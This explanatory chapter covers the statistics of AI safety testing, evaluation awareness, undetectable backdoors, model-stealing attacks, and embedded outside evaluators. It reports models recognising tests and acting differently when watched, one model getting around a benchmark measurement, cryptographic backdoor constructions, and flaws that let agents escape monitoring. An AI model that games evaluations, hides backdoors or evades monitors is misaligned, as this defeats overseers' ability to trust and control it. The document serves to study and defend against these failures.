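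Bertolino and Strigini recommend making internal errors visible to the tester without making the program fail more often in operation. Voas and Miller had also recommended exposing internal state, and this part of their advice avoids the problem. For example, a developer can have three teams write the same module independently and add a program that compares the results. If one result is wrong, the other two outvote it and the user gets the right answer, but the tester sees the disagreement. If a faulty program in the first row showed the tester an internal error on 1% of inputs and still failed only once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 clean tests would lower the expected failure rate to about one in 26 million.

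A developer who removes the checks before release ships a different program from the one that passed the tests. Bertolino and Strigini suggest leaving the checks in place where the program still runs fast enough, or running both versions on the same inputs and investigating any difference.

### The rule of three

A language model almost certainly has some input that makes it fail, so p is close to zero and no realistic number of tests will make perfection likely. A more useful question is how often the model could fail and still pass the tests. If it fails on a share θ of inputs, the probability of T clean tests is (1 − θ)^T. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

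θ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ 3 ÷ T

By the *rule of three*, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Over 100 million uses, that bound still allows about 30,000 failures. Lowering it to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

The rule holds only if the tests are independent. If a tester makes 10,000 requests by rewording 100 originals, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Every failure must also be recognised, and if the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

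Even a correct bound does not limit how often an attacker who chooses the inputs will succeed. The 0.03% is an average over the requests the tester sampled, and an attacker who knows one rare request that works can send it every time, as with the 32-bit fault described earlier. More random tests would lower the bound for ordinary users without making the attacker less successful.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

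A single run of each request shows only whether the model failed that time, not how close it came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest values in a small test to predict what will happen in a much larger one:

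1. The tester takes a sample of requests from the same source as those expected in use.
2. For each request, the tester estimates the elicitation probability by sampling many answers. If the unwanted answer is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate its probability directly from the model's output probabilities.
3. A program takes the ten highest values and fits a curve to how they rise as requests become rarer.
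4. The program extends the curve to the number of requests expected in use.

The curve is a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k are the fitted constants. Suppose one request in 100 reaches 0.0001 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.001. The value of −ln Q then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, one request in 10,000 will reach about 0.006 and one in 100,000 about 0.02. A developer could expect the worst of 100,000 requests to work about one time in 50, even though the worst in the sample of 1,000 would work only about one time in 1,000.

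Low probabilities can also add up over many requests. If each of 10,000 requests has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the sample was 900 requests and the prediction covered 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values instead of the highest ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates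 because they give developers a false sense of security.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, because these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5.

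The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many background instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

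These forecasts can make a clean test much more informative, but they extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a popular model receives billions of requests. They also assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who keep sending the same kind of request rather than changing their method after seeing the answers.

### When a model recognises the test

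Every estimate so far assumes that a model treats a test request like any other. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false even if the test requests closely resemble real ones.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. It asked each model to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the commercial models, the newest from each developer did best.

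The score depends on details of the method. Asking every model the same questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, because different models responded best to different questions. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects. But they measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that, during an ordinary task, it considers whether it is being tested.

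Models' reasoning text gives some evidence that they can recognize tests. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that newer models are less aware of being tested.

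A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six openly available models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, and that may be the case here.

Whether awareness changes behaviour is less clear. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published experiments on covert actions, where a model hides what it is doing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models took such actions. OpenAI and Apollo also trained models not to scheme. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, this training reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their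 situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

Other studies have found weaker or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that adding or removing such statements had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who changed awareness by steering activations and found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but this correlation alone doesn't show that awareness causes the safer behavior.

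Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. A model might behave worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that during a web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed which benchmark it was taking and found a way around the measurement.

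A clean test can prove much less if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of them. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 2,000 are evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.15% instead of 0.03%. Over 100 million uses, that bound allows up to 150,000 failures instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests give no useful bound. The tester usually can't calculate the correct bound, because a model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test.

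### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could build a model so that no practical test reveals its backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that this is possible in some cases. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but random checks miss rare inputs. The company could then sell a service that tells applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

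Their first construction works for any classifier, provided the tester can only send inputs and read answers. It uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer to whatever the attacker wants. Almost no ordinary input contains a valid signature, and without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree.

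This construction doesn't hide the signature check, so a tester who can read the model might notice it. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces those numbers with others that look equally random and contain a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input reverses the network's output.

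Both proofs depend on assumptions from cryptography. The first assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The second assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. No one has proved either assumption, but modern encryption relies on similar ones, so a general method for finding these backdoors would also be a major breakthrough in code-breaking.

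The result doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable. The TrojAI detectors found many, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning training data probably leave detectable traces. Their constructions that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights apply to networks with a single hidden layer, not the deep networks behind language models. The proofs also assume the tester has only the finished model. If the bank could verify the whole training process, including the choice of random numbers, it could rule out the second construction. Training the model a little further might not remove a backdoor, because the researchers proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training method no longer changes it.

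*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the second construction, the lattice-based backdoor. Anyone can efficiently make adversarial examples at least as strong as those from the backdoor without knowing the secret, so the secret gives the attacker no special power. The paper also extends the general result with a new construction, which allows networks with many layers. Its secret lets the attacker find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which no one else can do efficiently. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how strongly the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

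A user may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a number such as 100. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, and an attacker may know which. To calculate 37 + 25 safely, the user picks a random number, say 60, and has the program work out 37 + 60 = 97 and 25 − 60 = −35, which leaves a remainder of 65. The program then adds 97 and 65 to get 162, which leaves the correct answer, 62. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer nearly always gives the right result, because the attacker can't predict which inputs the program will receive.

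This method works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple mathematical functions. For tasks such as writing a program or summarising a letter, nobody knows a comparable way to split a request into random requests and recombine the answers. Adding random noise to the input is simpler, but an attacker can defeat it by making the model wrong on all inputs near the chosen one.

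*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a different limit on the threat. If an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training process has to learn the rule for which inputs are triggers from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

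Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers with a large value at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger instead depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing.

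The argument doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who used this method to build cryptographic backdoors into Transformers. The argument also doesn't explain how to find a poisoned backdoor. The defender in Kaneko's proof already has representative examples of the trigger, but a tester whose tests have all passed may not have any.

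## What exposure costs and who is given access

A bank that could check every step of a model's training could rule out some of the backdoors described in the previous section. The company that trained the model might refuse to share its training records, because they would also help competitors copy the model and attackers find its weak points. Information that makes a system easier to test often makes it easier to attack, so developers have to decide what to expose and to whom.

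### Test circuits that reveal keys

Chip makers faced this problem long before machine learning companies did. A chip keeps its state in many one-bit memory cells, most of which have no direct connection to its outside pins. To make the chip testable, designers add a *scan chain*, a circuit that links the cells into one long line in test mode. A tester can then load any pattern of bits, run the chip for one step, read out all the cells and compare them with the correct values. This lets the tester see and control almost all of the chip's state.

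An attacker can use the chain in the same way. Suppose a chip starts encrypting a message by comparing each bit with a bit of the secret key and storing 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The attacker sends the message 1011, stops the chip after this step and reads 0110 from the cells, so the key must be 1101. Real ciphers mix the bits much more thoroughly, but in 2004 Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri showed that a scan chain could reveal the key of a chip that used the Data Encryption Standard cipher.

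A *debug port* lets an engineer stop a device's processor and read or change its memory, which helps the engineer find out why a product failed. If the manufacturer leaves the port working, someone who steals the device may be able to copy its firmware and any keys stored with it.

Manufacturers often disable a chip's test port before sale or lock it behind a password. Some chips test themselves and report only a short summary, which protects the key but makes faults harder to diagnose. These measures also hinder honest outsiders, such as the firmware testers who found that manufacturers had disabled chips' tracing features. A solution with fewer drawbacks is to have the chip erase its keys whenever it enters test mode, since testers can still check every circuit with made-up keys.

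### What output probabilities gave away

A language model's output probabilities are also useful to both testers and attackers. Testers use them to measure how strongly a model has memorised a planted record or how close it came to a harmful answer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can use them to copy part of the model. The researchers recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary paid interface for less than $20. This layer's weights turn the final activations into a score for each token. The copy was nearly identical to the original, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack could not determine.

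The attack also revealed each model's width, the number of activations that enter the last layer. The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, figures that nobody outside OpenAI had been able to confirm. Width is often a guide to a model's total size, which many companies keep secret. Finding the width cost about $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $800 for another. The researchers estimated that recovering their last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, respectively, but did not try because they wanted to protect the weights.

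OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most possible defences take something away from ordinary customers. The attack relied on a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, which some use to keep answers in a fixed format. A provider can remove the setting. It can also refuse to combine the setting with output probabilities in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the probabilities also works but may make the model less useful. Hiding the probabilities while keeping the setting would only have slowed the attacker down, because the attack also works without them, though the most efficient version then needed about 15 times as many queries.

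Withholding a model's probabilities also makes testing harder. Testers can still estimate a probability by sampling answers, but an answer with a probability of 0.0001 appears only about once in 10,000 attempts.

It is unclear how much harm the restrictions prevented. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. They left open whether such theft is a greater threat than training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, which can be done without output probabilities. The attack is good evidence that an interface can leak more than its designers expect, but it doesn't show that every provider should hide its probabilities.

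### What logs cost the users

To detect this kind of attack, a provider might look for suspicious patterns in its customers' queries. But an attacker can divide the queries among many accounts, so the provider would have to pool all its users' queries. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling them can create significant privacy risks.

Logs of users' conversations also help diagnose failures, as Anthropic found when privacy rules slowed its search for the three Claude faults. But people tell language models about their health, work and families, and storing more conversations exposes more of this information if someone breaks into the logs or an employee misuses them.

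Courts can also demand records that a company meant to keep private or delete. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Reports by outside investigators may not stay private either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

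Companies can reduce the loss of privacy by handling test transcripts and customers' conversations differently. Transcripts of a company's own tests usually contain little about real users, so the company can keep them for a long time, and Anthropic's old transcripts revealed its three break-ins. A company could keep customers' conversations for a shorter time and let approved investigators read them only on its own machines. Researchers already work with sensitive health data this way, and staff check anything the researchers want to take away.

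### Does security have to survive publication?

Companies sometimes give safety as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI, for example, left the model's size, training method and hardware out of its GPT-4 report, citing both competition and safety.

*Kerckhoffs's principle* is the classic argument against relying on such secrecy. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Armies lose equipment and soldiers change sides, so the enemy will probably learn the design eventually. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing every cipher machine may take years. Making the design public also lets independent experts look for faults in it.

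Carlini and colleagues use a related argument to defend publishing their attack. The weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and another group discovered it independently at about the same time, so criminals could probably have found it too. They told the affected companies first and published only after defences were in place.

Kerckhoffs's principle limits what a system's security may depend on, but it doesn't require anyone to publish everything. A chip can use a public cipher and still block the scan chain that would reveal its key. Likewise, a company can publish how it tests a model without publishing its users' conversations or every internal signal its monitors use.

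The principle is harder to apply to a learned model because the weights are both the design and the secret. A company can't replace them as easily as a cipher key, since training a new model may take months. Anyone who obtains the weights can run white-box attacks or fine-tune away the model's refusals. No known training method makes a capable model safe against someone who has its weights and wants to misuse it.

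Companies have good reason to keep powerful models' weights secret, but they should still test their defences against adaptive attackers who know how those defences work.

### Giving testers more than the public gets

If publication is too risky and black-box access too limited, a company can give a few testers extra access. One arrangement is *staged access*, in which the company lets them test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 this way in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that expert testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards, so its testing gave no independent evidence that the fix worked.

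Other researchers test a model after its release. Companies' terms of use often forbid getting around safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose an account or face legal action. Under a *safe harbour*, the company promises not to retaliate if researchers follow certain rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and reporting faults privately first. In the work on stealing model weights, the researchers went further and obtained OpenAI's permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed that their measurements were correct and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers attacked only the five production models for which they could get permission in advance. One weakness of this arrangement is that a company can avoid a test by refusing permission.

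Testers who need to see a company's internal systems can connect remotely or work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be more secure, because a company that opens sensitive systems to the internet has to trust the tester's network and passwords. Working on-site also avoids the need to build a copy of the internal system for outsiders, who might find it hard to tell whether it was accurate.

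However, on-site testers can see and overhear more than the company intended, and they might later join a competitor. Other industries have rules for this. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised.

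Two short pilots in 2026 suggest that on-site testing can find faults that outsiders would miss. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, changing one setting could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, making Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

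METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found ways for agents to escape monitoring and security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

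Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of such assessments substantially outweigh the risks. The pilots support the claim about benefits, since a few people found real faults in a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about the risk of leaks, because few outsiders have had this access, and only for short periods.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires some outside scrutiny but leaves much of the detail to companies. Developers of general-purpose models can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories of the code's safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" assess models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also promise not to retaliate against outside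 evaluators who test a released model and follow certain rules, which is a form of safe harbour.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

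The Act also requires automatic logs of relevant events, but only for systems with high-risk uses. The companies that supply or use these systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they will mainly cover systems in use, not laboratory experiments like those that led to the break-ins of 2026.

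An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most capable models to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its safety provisions. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a developer had published and followed its framework without learning whether the framework was good enough. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

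### The pledges of September 2026

After the summer's break-ins, two companies promised more than these laws require. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

The negotiations that followed were largely about what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. It argued that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so it would give a few evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. Infobae's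 *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four pilots. The table compares two of them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Size or length | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but has no veto |
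| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with interviews of approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

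In the other two pilots, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally, and its work in the pilot is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's pilots don't provide the access that Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people,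 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The limits on publication may matter as much as the limits on access. An unreleased model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce couldn't publish results about a model like that. It can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the research teams would see them, but the public would have to rely on the committee. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

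Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and other practical costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a company for future contracts may hesitate to criticise it, even if its current contract guarantees editorial freedom.

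In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of withholding the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as "part of the training of one model". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer, which included OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

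The dispute matters because Apollo is assessing the claim, among others, that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers. A single training run could disprove this, but if Apollo finds nothing in that run, the problem could still have arisen in an earlier stage of training that Apollo didn't see. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain publicly which questions it couldn't assess.
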